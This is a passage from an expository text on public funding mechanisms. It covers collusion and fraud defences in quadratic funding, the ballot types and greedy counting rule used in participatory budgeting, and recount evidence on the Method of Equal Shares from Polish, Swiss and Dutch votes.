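City budget votes usually count every ballot equally, so a false voter adds only one ballot, with no bonus for splitting. But when few people vote, a handful of extra ballots can change the result. In Harlem's quadratic poll, only 70 votes separated the last project from the first. If voters had about 100 credits each, eight false voters could have moved the last project into first place.

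The organisers' check against the voter roll made such cheating difficult but shut out about one in five people who registered. Some may have been trying to vote where they had no right to, but a voter roll also leaves out non-citizens, children and people who have just moved, all of whom use parks and community centres. A looser check would have let more of them vote but made cheating easier. If a city checks little, finding no cheating is weak evidence that there was none.

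Even a perfect identity check would not have stopped Arkan, because his ten employees were real people who gave under their own names. Catching straw donors requires tracing where the money came from, which takes investigators and the power to demand bank records.

### Capping and discounting the match

Some defences limit how much cheats can take if they get through. Miller and colleagues report that most rounds on Gitcoin, the blockchain platform, cap the share of the pool that one project can receive and divide the excess among the others. A cap is easy to explain and calculate, but it also takes money from projects that are popular for good reasons, and a fraudster can get round it by entering several sham projects.

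The sponsor can instead cap the match that one account can bring in. In the *Review of Gitcoin Quadratic Funding Round 3* (2019), Buterin found that the first dollar from an account sometimes attracted more than $100 in matching funds. He suspected that convincing false accounts sold for about that much, so he suggested limiting each account to directing a few hundred dollars in matching funds. The first dollar can still attract a large match under this cap, so the cap works only if a false account costs more than the match it can bring in.

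Buterin's other idea was to limit the match for each pair of donors. Under the ordinary formula, the match is a sum over pairs, and two rich colluders can take nearly all of a fixed pool. If two people each put $100,000 into a sham fourth project alongside A, B and C, their full match is $200,000, which is scaled down to $951 of the $1,000 pool. They also get back the $200,000 they donated, because the project is theirs.

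Under the pair limit, the more two donors give to the same projects, the less the sponsor matches them as a pair. For each project that both support, multiply their two donations and take the square root, then add up the results to get T. The sponsor chooses a constant M, and the pair's total match before any scaling is

$$\frac{2MT}{M+T}$$

This is close to the ordinary match of 2T when T is small, and it can never exceed 2M. With M set at $10, the two colluders earn at most $20 before scaling. The table shows how the pool then divides:

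| | Share of $1,000, ordinary formula | Share of $1,000, pair limit |
|---|---|---|
| A, 100 donors of $1 | $47 | $988 |
| B, 1 donor of $100 | $0 | $0 |
| C, 4 donors of $25 | $1 | $9 |
| Sham project, 2 donors of $100,000 | $951 | $2 |

The limit works very well against a few people with a lot of money, but has little effect on one person who gives $1 from each of a hundred accounts, because every pair's T is then only $1. It also reduces funding for honest small groups. Without the colluders, C's four donors would have earned $29 under the ordinary formula and $9 under the limit.

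Critics of the proposal worried that it would disadvantage people who keep supporting the same projects because they share a cause, such as climate change. Buterin agreed that the limit gives less weight to strong shared preferences than the ordinary formula does, but argued that close-knit groups need the subsidy less because they already have ways to cooperate, including social pressure. He also pointed out that spreading gifts over ten climate projects costs a group no more than giving the same sum to one.

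Gitcoin used the pair limit in a 2019 round in which 477 people gave to 80 projects. One project that tested Ethereum software for bugs got $415 in matching funds instead of about $2,000, because most of its money came from two gifts of $4,500. A teaching project whose largest gift was $100 got $1,274 instead of $750. Buterin had hoped that the limit would favour projects that united separate camps, but he found no such effect in the data. It is not possible to tell from these figures whether the two large donors were colluding or just generous.

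Miller, Weyl and Erichsen (2023), in *Designing Pluralistic Mechanisms for Quadratic Funding*, introduced rules that use social ties to resist collusion. In the version that Gitcoin adopted late that year, the organiser sorts donors into groups and matches agreement between groups instead of between individuals. If each donor belongs to one group, the rule treats the whole group as a single donor. For A's hundred donors of $1, the match before scaling would be:

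| How the 100 donors are grouped | Match |
|---|---|
| Everyone separate | $9,900 |
| 10 groups of 10 | $900 |
| 2 groups of 50 | $100 |
| 1 group | $0 |

The results depend on how people are grouped. A city might use neighbourhoods and a company its departments, but Gitcoin knew little about its donors, so it treated the supporters of each project as a group. Someone who gave to several projects belonged partly to each group, in proportion to their gifts. A volunteer who ran rounds complained that this penalises people who independently judge the same projects to be good. It also lets cheats recover part of the match by spreading their donations. Twenty false accounts that give $1 each to a sham project, and nothing to anyone else, earn no match. If each also gives $1 to a different real project, the sham project's match rises to $190, half of what the ordinary formula would pay.

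Of 38 rounds on Gitcoin after the rule's introduction, 32 used it alone or blended with the ordinary formula. All eight volunteers whom Miller and colleagues interviewed thought it divided money better, but four worried that it weakened the incentive to recruit donors, because one more gift no longer always raised the match. Miller and colleagues say that they did not design the rule mainly to stop fraud, and their evidence is about satisfaction, not how much money cheats took. Donors to these rounds used cryptocurrency accounts, so a city with a register of residents would face different problems and might need the discount less.

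### Secret ballots and open records

A secret ballot protects quadratic voting against both bribery and vote trading, because nobody can check how anyone else voted. A bribed voter can take the money and vote as they please, and a voter who promised to trade votes can break the promise without the other person finding out.

The number of votes each person buys must also be secret. Park and Rivest, in *Towards Secure Quadratic Voting*, give an example in which v votes cost v² cents and officials publish a list of what people paid, without names or choices. A buyer finds two people who already favour a candidate, gives each $42.13 and tells them to spend exactly that. Hardly anyone else will pay such an odd sum, so the buyer can check the list to see whether they did. For $84.26, the buyer gets about 130 votes that would have cost one person $168.52. Ballots that use credits have a similar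 weakness if officials publish each one in full, since a voter can make an anonymous ballot recognisable to a buyer by casting an agreed pattern of votes on minor items.

Park and Rivest illustrate what is needed with a fanciful scheme. Voters buy blocks of wax, v grams for v² cents, and drop them into a sealed container for each candidate. Officials melt the wax before opening the containers, so they can weigh the total but nobody can recover the individual blocks. Practical versions use encryption that adds up votes without revealing them. Neither method helps when people vote at home, because a vote buyer can watch them. Park and Rivest leave collusion itself unsolved and warn that any high-stakes use would have to deal with it.

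Secrecy also makes cheating harder to detect. Reporters at The City found several of Adams's donors who admitted that someone had repaid them, but they could do this only because they knew who the donors were. An organiser can reduce the conflict between secrecy and detection by publishing who took part but not what they chose, as election officials in many places do. This is less useful for donations, because detecting a suspicious pattern usually requires knowing who gave to which project.

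Legislators are different, because their constituents are entitled to know how they vote. A Denver judge stopped Colorado's anonymous polls on those grounds. But publishing the ballots also makes vote trades enforceable, because members can check that everyone kept the deal. Members of a caucus are well placed to trade, since they know one another, meet every week and have favourite bills of their own. Legislators traded votes long before quadratic voting existed, but the square root gives them an extra reason to. If ten members split their credits equally over their ten favourite bills, each bill gets 31.6 votes, instead of the 10 it would get if each member spent all their credits on their own favourite.

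## Participatory budgeting: from residents' proposals to a list of winners

False donors matter most where private donations influence how public money is spent. In participatory budgeting the money is public from the start, and the main problem is how to compare proposals when, for example, there are fifty and only enough money for ten. Separate pledge drives could not solve this problem.

### The yearly cycle

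The council first decides how much to spend. Greensboro, North Carolina, sets aside about $100,000 for each city district, while Paris spent roughly €75 million in 2023 (Flanigan and Volić, *The New Mathematics of Democracy*, 2026). Polish law requires every major city to spend at least 0.5 per cent of its annual budget on participatory budgeting (Faliszewski, Flis and colleagues, *Participatory Budgeting*, 2023). Many cities then split the money between districts.

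Residents submit ideas online, on paper forms or at workshops. Organisers merge overlapping ideas, and volunteers often work with city staff to develop them into specific proposals. For example, a complaint about a dark park might become a proposal for twelve lamps.

Officials then check whether each proposal is feasible, legal and safe, and estimate its cost. *Participatory budgeting* (Kotanidis and Recchia, 2024), a briefing for the European Parliament, also lists environmental impact, equality and the funder's own priorities as possible tests. Some cities cap the cost of each project so that one cannot use up the whole budget. Researchers have studied this stage much less than the vote, though it can matter as much, because nobody can vote for a project that officials have rejected, and a high cost estimate can keep a popular one from being funded.

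The vote may be open to people who cannot vote in ordinary elections. In August 2026, residents as young as 11 helped decide how to spend $1.7 million in one district of Albuquerque, New Mexico (Frederick 2026, *Albuquerque District 6 voters can weigh in on how to spend $1.7M*). Organisers use text messages, personal details or codes to verify voters, and can cancel ineligible ballots afterwards. They then apply a counting rule to the remaining ballots to get a list of winners. City departments build the winning projects while residents submit ideas for the next round.

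### From assemblies to ballots

Porto Alegre in southern Brazil started participatory budgeting in 1989, after Olívio Dutra of the Workers' Party became mayor. His government wanted to direct money to the poor and weaken a system in which politicians handed out public works as favours. Residents met in open assemblies across the city, argued about whether sewers or paving should come first, and elected delegates who negotiated the list of works with officials. A council of elected residents divided the money for new works among the city's regions. Its formula gave more to regions that had more people or lacked the service in question, so poor areas could get more per head than rich ones.

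In the project ballots now common in Europe and North America, residents still propose projects but attend far fewer meetings. They can vote alone in a few minutes, so people who can't spare several evenings can take part. But voters no longer have to hear why a neighbour needs a sewer more than they need a bench, and the usual vote count, unlike Porto Alegre's system, makes no allowance for need.

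The number of programmes is uncertain. The 2019 edition of the World Atlas of Participatory Budgeting counted between 11,690 and 11,825 in 71 countries. Europe had about 4,600, South America 3,100, Asia 2,800 and North America 178. National laws account for many of them. Kotanidis and Recchia credit Poland's 2018 law with much of the European total, and Peru's rules produced 1,869 local programmes. The Atlas includes programmes in schools, universities and companies, but leaves out purely consultative ones.

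Oficina's web summary, *Orçamentos participativos no mundo*, gives two counts of participatory budgeting programmes for the period after the pandemic began, 10,081 and 4,032, without explaining the difference. The lower one may leave out programmes that had paused. Flanigan and Volić put the present reach at more than 7,000 jurisdictions. Brazil has largely abandoned the practice since its 2020 municipal elections, and Porto Alegre suspended its process in 2017, but other places are still starting programmes. Columbus, Ohio, launched one for infrastructure in July 2026, according to *Ohio city launches digital platform for new participatory budgeting program* (Levinson, 2026).

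### What voters write on the ballot

Cities use four main types of ballot:

| Ballot | What a voter does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Ticks up to a fixed number of projects | Warsaw: up to 15 local and 10 citywide; Wrocław: one of each |
| Ranking | Puts a few favourites in order | Kraków: 3, 2 and 1 points for three projects |
| Points | Divides a fixed number of points freely | Częstochowa: 10 points |
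| Knapsack | Picks any projects that together fit the budget | Madrid and Reykjavik |

Harlem's quadratic ballot was a variant of the points ballot. The name "knapsack" comes from a puzzle about packing the most value into a bag of limited size.

Approval ballots are the traditional choice in the United States and the easiest to explain, but they don't show how voters weigh projects against their cost. A voter who would rather repair two playgrounds for $50,000 each than build a new one for $100,000 cannot express that preference. The number of projects a voter may approve also matters, because a small project is unlikely to be anyone's favourite if voters may choose only one. Faliszewski and colleagues found fewer cheap proposals in Wrocław than in Warsaw, and suspect that Wrocław's one-vote ballot discourages people from submitting them.

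A team at Stanford University built a free voting platform for American cities and used it to compare ballots on real projects. After people had cast an official approval vote, the researchers invited them to fill in a knapsack ballot on the same list. Goel, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2020), in *Knapsack Voting for Participatory Budgeting*, found that the knapsack winners were cheaper in all four places:

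| | Average cost of a winner, approval | Average cost of a winner, knapsack |
|---|---|---|
| New York, District 5 | 18% of the budget | 14% |
| New York, District 8 | 20% | 12% |
| Boston, 2015 | 27% | 18% |
| Cambridge, 2015 | 15% | 10% |

Only 7 per cent of voters in Boston and 30 per cent in Cambridge completed the extra ballot, and they may not have been typical. Gelauff and Goel (2024), in *Rank, Pack, or Approve*, partly avoided this problem by comparing two ballots from the same person in 17 elections. The average project a voter picked was significantly more expensive on the approval ballot in 13 of them and significantly cheaper in two. There was no such pattern for the most expensive project each voter picked, which cost significantly more under approval in five elections and under knapsack in another five.

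Under a budget limit, voters seem to keep their expensive favourite and economise on the rest, partly because the limit forces them to. Once a voter has put a $600,000 playground into a $1 million budget, only projects of up to $400,000 still fit. Gelauff and Goel tested this by using ranked ballots to work out what each voter would have chosen under a budget limit and under a limit of four projects. In most elections, the budget limit gave cheaper selections even though the preferences were identical. A cheaper list is therefore weak evidence that voters thought harder about value.

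In a more direct test, Goel and colleagues showed some voters random pairs of projects and asked which would bring the community more benefit per dollar. They scored each set of winners by how often voters preferred a funded dollar to an unfunded one, minus how often they preferred the reverse. In Cambridge the knapsack winners scored 0.40 and the approval winners 0.30, a gap of about three standard errors. In Boston the scores were 0.26 and 0.20, a gap that could easily be chance. These results modestly favour knapsack voting, but the test measures value per dollar, which knapsack ballots encourage voters to consider, and Goel and colleagues don't claim that the knapsack winners do more good for society.

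Filling a budget on a knapsack ballot does not take much longer than approving projects. Half of Boston's voters finished the approval ballot within 61 seconds in 2015, and half finished an official knapsack ballot within 86 seconds in 2016, with ten projects on each. Across 121 elections, people were somewhat more likely to abandon a knapsack ballot than an approval one. The researchers consider the question open because, when they assigned extra ballots at random, fewer people abandoned the knapsack version than the ranking one.

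Paper ballots are a bigger obstacle to knapsack voting, since few people will keep adding up costs by hand. In 2016 Boston's paper voters ranked their top four projects by value for money, and the organisers went down each list adding projects that fitted the budget. The winners were the same as on the online knapsack ballots.

### The greedy rule

The vast majority of cities use the greedy rule, whatever the type of ballot. The organiser funds projects in order of votes received, skipping any that cost more than the remaining budget, until the money runs out.

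Suppose a town has a budget of 100 and ten voters. Six live in the north and approve two northern projects, N1 and N2. Four live in the south and approve S1.

| Project | Cost | Votes | Money left when its turn comes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | 50 | 6 | 100 | funded |
| N2 | 50 | 6 | 50 | funded |
| S1 | 40 | 4 | 0 | not funded |

The north has 60 per cent of the voters and gets all the money. Ranking projects by votes per euro would not help, because N1 and N2 would still come first, with 0.12 votes per euro compared with 0.10 for S1.

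The greedy rule funds N1 and N2, which together satisfy twelve approvals, while N1 and S1 would satisfy ten. If every approved project is worth the same to each supporter, the greedy result gives the higher total value. But a second northern project is probably worth less to the northerners than the first. If it is worth less than two-thirds as much, funding N1 and S1 gives both a higher total value and a more even split.

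Cities differ in what they do with leftover money. If projects costing 70, 50 and 30 finish in that order and the budget is 100, the greedy rule funds the first and third. The city could instead put the 30 left after the first project towards the second, or save it for next year. Amsterdam stops at the first project that doesn't fit, according to Pabulib, an open library of participatory budgeting votes.

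### Who gets the money

The ten-voter town is an extreme case, but real votes come close to it. Under the greedy rule, the largest bloc can decide how the entire budget is spent if its members agree on enough projects. Flanigan and Volić report that in the Polish municipality of Wieliczka, the greedy rule would have funded nothing in the southern part. In Aarau, Switzerland, it would have chosen only citywide projects and ones in the central district. Both results come from recounting actual ballots, since both places used a fairer rule, the Method of Equal Shares.

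Pabulib has also worked out how many voters got none of the projects they approved under the official results:

| Election | Voters | Got nothing they approved |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, Centrum district, 2022 | 10,081 | 1% |
| Warsaw, citywide projects, 2026 | 61,668 | 9% |
| Łódź, 2025 | 60,272 | 25% |
| Budapest, 2024 | 28,943 | 35% |

The cities are hard to compare because voters who can choose more projects are more likely to see at least one of them win. A voter also counts as having got something even if only one of their ten choices won and it was a cheap bench.

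Costly projects also have an advantage, because a vote for a €1 million road counts the same as a vote for a €10,000 summer course. Suppose 51 of 101 voters approve only one project, which costs the entire budget of 100, and the other 50 all approve the same ten projects, which cost 10 each. The greedy rule funds the large project because it has one more vote than each of the others, and the 50 voters get none of their ten projects.

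In Warsaw's Bielany district in 2020, education projects drew 35 per cent of the votes and got 6 per cent of the money, according to *Reduce overspending on the most popular categories*, a page on a website that promotes the Method of Equal Shares. Public space, the environment and transport drew 34 per cent of the votes and got 55 per cent of the money. Most of the education proposals were small, such as summer courses. A simulated count under the Method of Equal Shares gave education 27 per cent, so the gap was not simply due to a lack of education projects to fund. Szczupska, a social scientist in Warsaw, found that choices move towards cheaper projects if either the ballot or the count takes cost into account.

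### Quotas by district

Most large cities concerned about neglected areas give each district its own budget, usually in proportion to population, and hold a separate vote there. In the ten-voter town, the north would get 60 and the south 40, enough to fund N1 and S1. District budgets also protect areas where few people vote. In Warsaw in 2022, turnout ranged from 3.2 to 10 per cent of residents across districts, so a single citywide count would have given the district with the highest turnout about three times as many ballots per resident as the one with the lowest.

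But a quota addresses only the division the city designed it for. Suppose four of the six northerners drive and approve two car parks that cost 30 each, while the other two cycle and approve a bike shelter that costs 20. The car parks use up the northern quota of 60, so the cyclists get nothing, as the south did before the quota. Warsaw had separate district budgets in 2025, yet a fifth of voters in the Praga-Południe district got none of the local projects they approved. A city could add quotas for transport, age groups or schools, but each one divides the money into smaller pots, and officials have to guess in advance how large each pot should be.

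Bad guesses waste money. In 2021 Warsaw voters considered two plans for Modlińska Street, described in *How to deal with city districts?*, a page on the same website:

| | Pot | Cost (złoty) | Votes | Votes from the local district |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New plants | citywide | 435,000 | 12,463 | 4,365 |
| New pavement | Białołęka district | 630,000 | 1,932 | 1,932 |

The pavement won and the plants lost because they competed for separate budgets. Even the people of Białołęka preferred the cheaper plan by more than two to one. When districts vote separately, residents also usually can't support a playground next to their child's school if it is in another district.

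### When honest approval backfires

Voters who approve every project they like can cause their favourite to lose. Suppose Vera wants a pond most but would also like a bus shelter. Each costs 60, the budget is 100, and both have 40 votes without hers. If she approves both, they stay tied and the shelter may win. If she approves only the pond, the pond wins.

A limit on ticks creates another problem, as in this example adapted from Goel and colleagues. Vera may approve two projects, and the budget is 400. Without her ballot the votes stand as follows, and the museum wins ties:

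| Project | Cost | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Park | 200 | 100 |
| Museum | 200 | 50 |
| Trees | 100 | 50 |
| Benches | 100 | 50 |
| Skate ramp | 200 | 20 |

Her favourites are the park and the skate ramp, but voting for them would change nothing, because the park wins without her vote and the ramp loses even with it. The city would fund the park and the museum. If she votes for the trees and the benches instead, each reaches 51 votes and together they replace the museum, which is better for her if she prefers them to the museum.

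Even when voters agree about everything and vote honestly, they may not fund the best set of projects. Goel and colleagues give an example with a $300 budget and one vote per person. Project A costs $300 and is the best single project, but B and C, which cost $200 and $100, would together do more good. Everyone votes for A, so it wins and B and C go unfunded.

Knapsack voting solves this last problem, since everyone can pick B and C. Goel and colleagues also proved that it makes honesty the best strategy if the city can fund any part of a project and voters care only about how much of the budget goes where they would have put it. With a budget of 100 euros, each voter in effect casts 100 one-euro votes, and the city funds the 100 euros with the most support. Vera can never gain by moving a vote from a euro she wants spent to one she doesn't. This doesn't contradict Gibbard's theorem, which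 covers voters who may rank the outcomes in any order.

When each project must be funded in full or not at all, voters can again gain by misreporting their preferences. Suppose the budget is 5, and a pond, swings and a shelter cost 2, 2 and 3. Without Vera's ballot, they have 15, 11 and 10 votes, and ties go to the costlier project. Vera would most like the swings and the shelter, and prefers the shelter of the two. If she votes for that pair, the pond and the swings win. If she votes for the pond and the shelter instead, the shelter ties with the swings at 11 votes and wins the tie, so the pond and the shelter are funded. Goel and colleagues show that a voter's gain from misreporting in this way is never worth more than about one project.

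To use any of these tricks, a voter needs a good guess at how others will vote, which is hard to make when the projects are new each year and nobody polls the voters. The tricks also help only people whose projects are close to winning. In the ten-voter town, the four southerners cannot get S1 funded however they vote. They would have to persuade three northerners to approve it too.

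## The Method of Equal Shares: giving each voter a part of the budget

The Method of Equal Shares would let the southerners of the ten-voter town win a project. It starts by giving each voter a tenth of the budget, which can be spent only on projects that voter supports. The northern majority therefore controls only 60 per cent of the money.

Computer scientists Dominik Peters, Grzegorz Pierczyński and Piotr Skowron published the rule in 2021. According to the 2023 survey *The (Computational) Social Choice Take on Indivisible Participatory Budgeting*, they built on a rule for electing committees that Peters and Skowron had introduced the year before. The shares are used only to count the votes, so residents receive no money, and they can vote with the same ballots as before.

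### How the count works

The organiser divides the budget equally among the people who voted and then repeats three steps:

1. Check which projects their supporters can still afford together, and drop the others.
2. Work out a price for each project that remains. Its supporters split the cost as evenly as possible. Anyone who has less than an equal part left pays all they have, and the others make up the difference. The price is the most that any supporter pays, divided by the satisfaction that supporter gets from the project.
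3. Fund the project with the lowest price and deduct the payments from its supporters' shares.

The count ends when no group of supporters can afford another project. In symbols, if voter i has $b_i$ left and would get satisfaction $u_i(p)$ from project p, the price is the number α that solves

$$\sum_i \min\bigl(b_i,\ \alpha\, u_i(p)\bigr) = \text{cost}(p)$$

Ticks on a ballot don't show how much satisfaction a project gives, so the organiser has to make an assumption. One is that a project satisfies its supporters in proportion to its cost. If all v supporters can pay equal shares, the price per unit of satisfaction is 1/v, so the count starts with the most popular project that its supporters can afford. The other is that every approved project gives the same satisfaction, so the count starts with the project that has the lowest cost per supporter. Faliszewski and colleagues point out that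 the greedy rule already makes the first assumption, since funding projects in order of votes maximises satisfaction only if expensive projects are worth more.

Under the first assumption, the town's count goes like this, with N1 winning its tie with N2:

| | N1 | N2 | S1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Supporters' money at the start | 6 × 10 = 60 | 6 × 10 = 60 | 4 × 10 = 40 |
| Each supporter would pay | 8.33 | 8.33 | 10 |
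| Price | 0.17, funded first | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Supporters' money after N1 | | 6 × 1.67 = 10 | 40 |
| Result | funded | out of reach | funded |

The town funds N1 and S1 for 90 and has 10 left over, all of it from the northerners' shares. The second assumption gives the same result, because N1 costs each supporter 8.33 and S1 costs each 10.

### Money that nobody can spend

Only 10 of the 100 is left, too little for any project in the town. Most real counts leave far more. Faliszewski and colleagues reran votes from seven Polish cities and found that the basic method spent on average 32 per cent of the money in a single citywide count and 50 per cent when each district voted separately. *Method of Equal Shares with Bounded Overspending* (2024) gives an average of 45 per cent spent in real elections.

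Suppose ten voters share a budget of 100 equally, so each has 10. Five approve a library that costs 60, four approve a playground that costs 40, and the tenth approves only a kiosk that costs 30. The playground's supporters have exactly enough to fund it. The library's supporters have only 50, so they get nothing, and 60 of the budget stays unspent although it would cover the library.

The usual repair raises every share by one unit and reruns the count from the start. The organiser repeats this until no other project fits into the remaining budget, or until the next increase would produce a list that costs too much, and keeps the last list that fits. In this example, shares of 12 are enough for the library, and the two projects use up the whole budget. The shares now add up to 120, but spending stays within the budget because the kiosk's supporter cannot spend theirs and the playground's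 supporters have some left. In the Polish reruns, the repair raised average spending to 98 per cent of the budget in citywide counts and 88 per cent in separate district counts. A city can then use the greedy rule to spend what remains.

The repair does not change the outcome in the town with N1, N2 and S1, because N2 costs 50 and only 10 is left. If the organiser raised the shares anyway, the northerners could afford N2 only once each share reached 16.67, and the three projects would then cost 140.

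### What the guarantee covers

*An Adaptive and Verifiably Proportional Method for Participatory Budgeting* (2023) formally defines the method's main guarantee, extended justified representation. The guarantee applies when every member of a group of voters approves every project in some set, and the group's share of the electorate is at least as large as the share of the budget needed to fund the set. At least one member must then approve at least as many winning projects as the set contains.

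The southerners are 40 per cent of the voters and S1 costs 40 per cent of the budget, so the guarantee requires funding a project that at least one of them approved. S1 is the only such project, so the greedy result, N1 and N2, breaks the guarantee. The northerners are 60 per cent of the voters and N1 costs half the budget, so they are entitled to one project. They would be entitled to both only if they made up the whole town.

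The guarantee holds because such a group can pay for its set out of its own shares. A member can run out of money only by paying for other projects, and the method picks those only if their price is at least as low. When satisfaction depends on cost, the method meets a slightly weaker guarantee that allows a shortfall of up to one project. Raising the shares doesn't weaken the guarantee, since a group that could afford its projects before can still afford them afterwards.

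The definition guarantees something to one member of the group, and the others may get less. It also applies only if members agree on particular projects. If the four southerners each approved a different project costing 40, each would have 10 to put towards it and none of the projects would win, even though the four make up 40 per cent of the voters. Voters who share a concern but back rival projects to address it can lose in the same way.

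### Hiding support for a sure winner

The guarantee does not make honest voting each person's best strategy. Suppose ten voters have a budget of 100 and three projects:

| | Cost | Supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Pond | 60 | all ten |
| Benches | 28 | seven voters |
| Bus shelter | 16 | Vera and the other two |

If everybody votes honestly, the pond costs each voter 6 and leaves them 4. The seven have exactly the 28 they need for the benches. Vera and her two friends have the remaining 12, which is not enough for the shelter.

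If Vera leaves the pond off her ballot, the other nine buy it at 6.67 each and have 3.33 each left. The benches' supporters then have only 23.33 between them, so the benches lose. Vera still has her full 10, which with her friends' money makes 16.67, enough for the shelter. She gets both projects by letting her neighbours pay for the pond. This is free riding, and if enough people tried it, the pond could lose.

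Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Project Performance in Participatory Budgeting*, note that under this method a project can lose because its supporters also approved projects that won. They suggest telling proposers about this so that they can plan their next campaign. Proposers who know this have a reason to ask supporters to vote for nothing else. Better design cannot remove this incentive entirely. Peters proved in 2018, for the simpler case of electing committees, that no rule that always selects a single committee can satisfy even weak forms of both proportionality and resistance to this kind of manipulation.

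There is little evidence on how many voters do this. In the first real vote held under the method, half the voters approved just one project, although they could approve as many as they liked. Someone saving a whole share for a favourite would vote this way, but so would a parent whose school had asked for support, so the ballots alone can't be used to tell the two apart.

### Wieliczka, Świecie and Aarau

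That first vote took place in April 2023 in Wieliczka, a Polish municipality near Kraków, which set aside 1 million złoty (about €220,000) for environmental projects and named it the Green Million. The method's developers helped with the count and published an analysis, *Wieliczka Zielony Milion ("Green Million") 2023* (2023). Each of the 6,586 voters started with an equal share of about 151 złoty. The repair raised this to 313 złoty, so the shares added up to about twice the budget. Thirty of the 64 projects won, at a total cost of 995,079 złoty.

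Cheap projects needed far fewer votes than expensive ones. A green corner costing 8,300 złoty won with 101 votes, while a pocket park costing 92,000 lost with 129 because its supporters had only about 40,000 between them. An outdoor lesson project in the village of Mietniów cost 50,000 złoty, and its supporters had 49,998 left when its turn came. Funding it would have brought the total to about 1,045,000 złoty, which was over budget, so its cost was probably what kept the organisers from raising the shares any further.

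Wieliczka's rules also included what the developers call a comparison step, a check against the standard count. Their analysis compares the two results:

| | Method of Equal Shares | Greedy rule |
|---|---|---|
| Voters who got nothing they approved | 18% | 28% |
| The same, among voters who approved at least two projects | 9% | 15% |
| Winning projects that the average voter had approved | 1.61 | 1.47 |
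| Farthest any resident lives from a winning project | 3.4 km | 6.1 km |

The greedy rule would have funded four larger projects, with 1,453 votes in total, instead of eleven smaller ones with 2,414. People might have voted differently under the greedy rule, so the comparison shows only how the two rules' results differ on the same ballots.

Świecie, a Polish municipality of about 33,000 people, used the method that September to allocate 1.07 million złoty. According to *Świecie 2023*, 17 of the 22 projects won. Because only five projects lost, the vote is a weak test of the method. Voters had to choose at least three projects, which made it less likely that a voter's share would go unused because their only choice had no chance of winning.

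Aarau in Switzerland tried the method in June 2023 with a much smaller sum, CHF 50,000. *Aarau Stadtidee 2023* reports that 1,800 voters each divided 10 points among at least three of 33 projects. The city's own final report, by Odermatt, Good and Najdl (2025), *Stadtidee*, gives about 1,700 voters, against a target of 5,000. Of these voters, 1,330 lived in Aarau, about 6 per cent of its 22,000 residents. Seventeen projects won, compared with the seven that the greedy rule would have funded. The winners included summer film nights at the swimming pool (CHF 10,000) and a tour about plaited bread (CHF 1,500).

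A few other places followed. In April 2025 the University of Warsaw (2025), where Pierczyński and Skowron work, named Winterthur in Switzerland and Assen in the Netherlands as adopters. It also reported that the council of Pruszków, near Warsaw, had chosen the method for its whole participatory budget of about 2.2 million złoty. The university called this a first for Poland, although Świecie seems to have done the same two years earlier on a smaller scale. None of Poland's largest cities had adopted the method by then.

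It is easier to find out which places adopted the rule than whether they kept it. In May 2026 *Election Results*, the developers' list of votes held under the method, still had only the three from 2023. Aarau had run its vote as a trial, and its final report discusses a second round only as a possibility. Three places tried the rule in its first year and perhaps three more in the next two, so it has not spread quickly, given that thousands of programmes could use it.

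### Recounting old votes

Most of the evidence comes from applying the new rule to old ballots. Faliszewski and colleagues, who include the method's three inventors, did this with ballots collected in Pabulib. They found that in Warsaw's citywide counts, the Method of Equal Shares would have cut the proportion of voters with none of their approved projects funded from 16 to 6 per cent. The average voter would have had 43 per cent more of their approved projects funded, but 13 per cent less money spent on projects they approved.

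Those gains came from comparing the ordinary greedy rule with the version of Equal Shares that treats satisfaction as growing with cost. When both rules treated every project as worth the same, so that the greedy rule ranked projects by votes per złoty, the differences were small. A good part of the improvement may therefore come from taking cost into account, which a city could do without giving each voter a share of the budget. But ranking by votes per euro would still leave the southerners of the ten-voter town with nothing, so the shares matter most where one group outnumbers another on every project.

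They also matter for dividing money between districts. Faliszewski and colleagues measured how far the spending that each district's voters had supported differed, on average, from what that number of voters would be due:

| | Separate district votes, greedy rule | One citywide vote, greedy rule | One citywide vote, Equal Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraków | 24% | 23% | 8% |
| Warsaw | 41% | 41% | 20% |
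| Wrocław | 26% | 22% | 15% |
| Katowice | 26% | 51% | 19% |

A city that used the method might not need district quotas, and residents could then support projects across district boundaries. But each district's share would depend on how many people vote, so a district with low turnout would get less money per resident. Faliszewski and colleagues see this as a fair reward for turning out, but suggest that a city that disagrees could give voters from low-turnout districts larger starting shares.

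The type of ballot also made less difference. In cities where voters had given points, the researchers replaced the points with ticks and counted again. Under the Method of Equal Shares, 78 to 87 per cent of the spending stayed with the same projects, compared with about 40 per cent under a citywide greedy count. A city using the method could therefore choose the simplest ballot without changing the result much.

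*An Empirical Analysis of Participatory Budgeting in Amsterdam* (Nelissen, 2023), a smaller study done as a student project at the city's university, covered 35 neighbourhood votes held between 2019 and 2022, most with budgets in the hundreds of thousands of euros. The method would have moved between 17 and 21 per cent of the money to different projects, depending on how leftover money was handled. More projects would have won, and the typical winner would have been cheaper. Nelissen found the results fairer on every measure of equality between voters, though total satisfaction was slightly lower. The division of money between topics, such as greenery and youth work, did not come significantly closer to what voters had asked for. In Warsaw, by contrast, the greedy rule's spending was further from the voters' mix of topics in 93 per cent of district votes.

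These voters, and the residents who proposed the projects, all expected a greedy count. If the rule changed, people would probably propose cheaper projects and vote differently, so the recounts are better evidence of how the two rules divide money than of what a city would get after switching.

### Popular projects that lose

The most common complaint about the method is that it can reject one of the most popular projects, as it did with the third most popular project in Aarau. Maharjan, Majumdar and Pournaras (2024), in *Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises?*, recounted 811 elections from Pabulib and found that the four most popular projects were less likely to win under the method than under the greedy rule.

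The method's developers reply that a vote total ignores cost, so the greedy rule lets supporters of an expensive project spend other people's money. The Method of Equal Shares also gives proposers a reason to economise, because each cut in a project's cost lowers the number of votes it needs. Under the greedy rule, a higher cost rarely hurts a popular project, so proposers have little reason not to inflate it or bundle several ideas together.

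That reply doesn't cover every case. In the earlier example of 101 voters, the greedy rule funded the one project that 51 of them wanted (say a road costing the whole budget of 100) and none of the ten that the other 50 wanted (say summer courses costing 10 each). Under the Method of Equal Shares, the road's supporters start with about 50, half of what they need. As the shares rise, the other group buys more courses, and it has nine by the time the road's supporters can afford the road. Buying the road as well would take the total to 190, so the organiser stops, and the last 10 can go to the tenth course. The smaller group then gets the whole budget, the reverse of the greedy result. A comparison step like Wieliczka's would at least reveal such a case. *Method of Equal Shares with Bounded Overspending* proposes a variant that lets supporters exceed their shares within limits.

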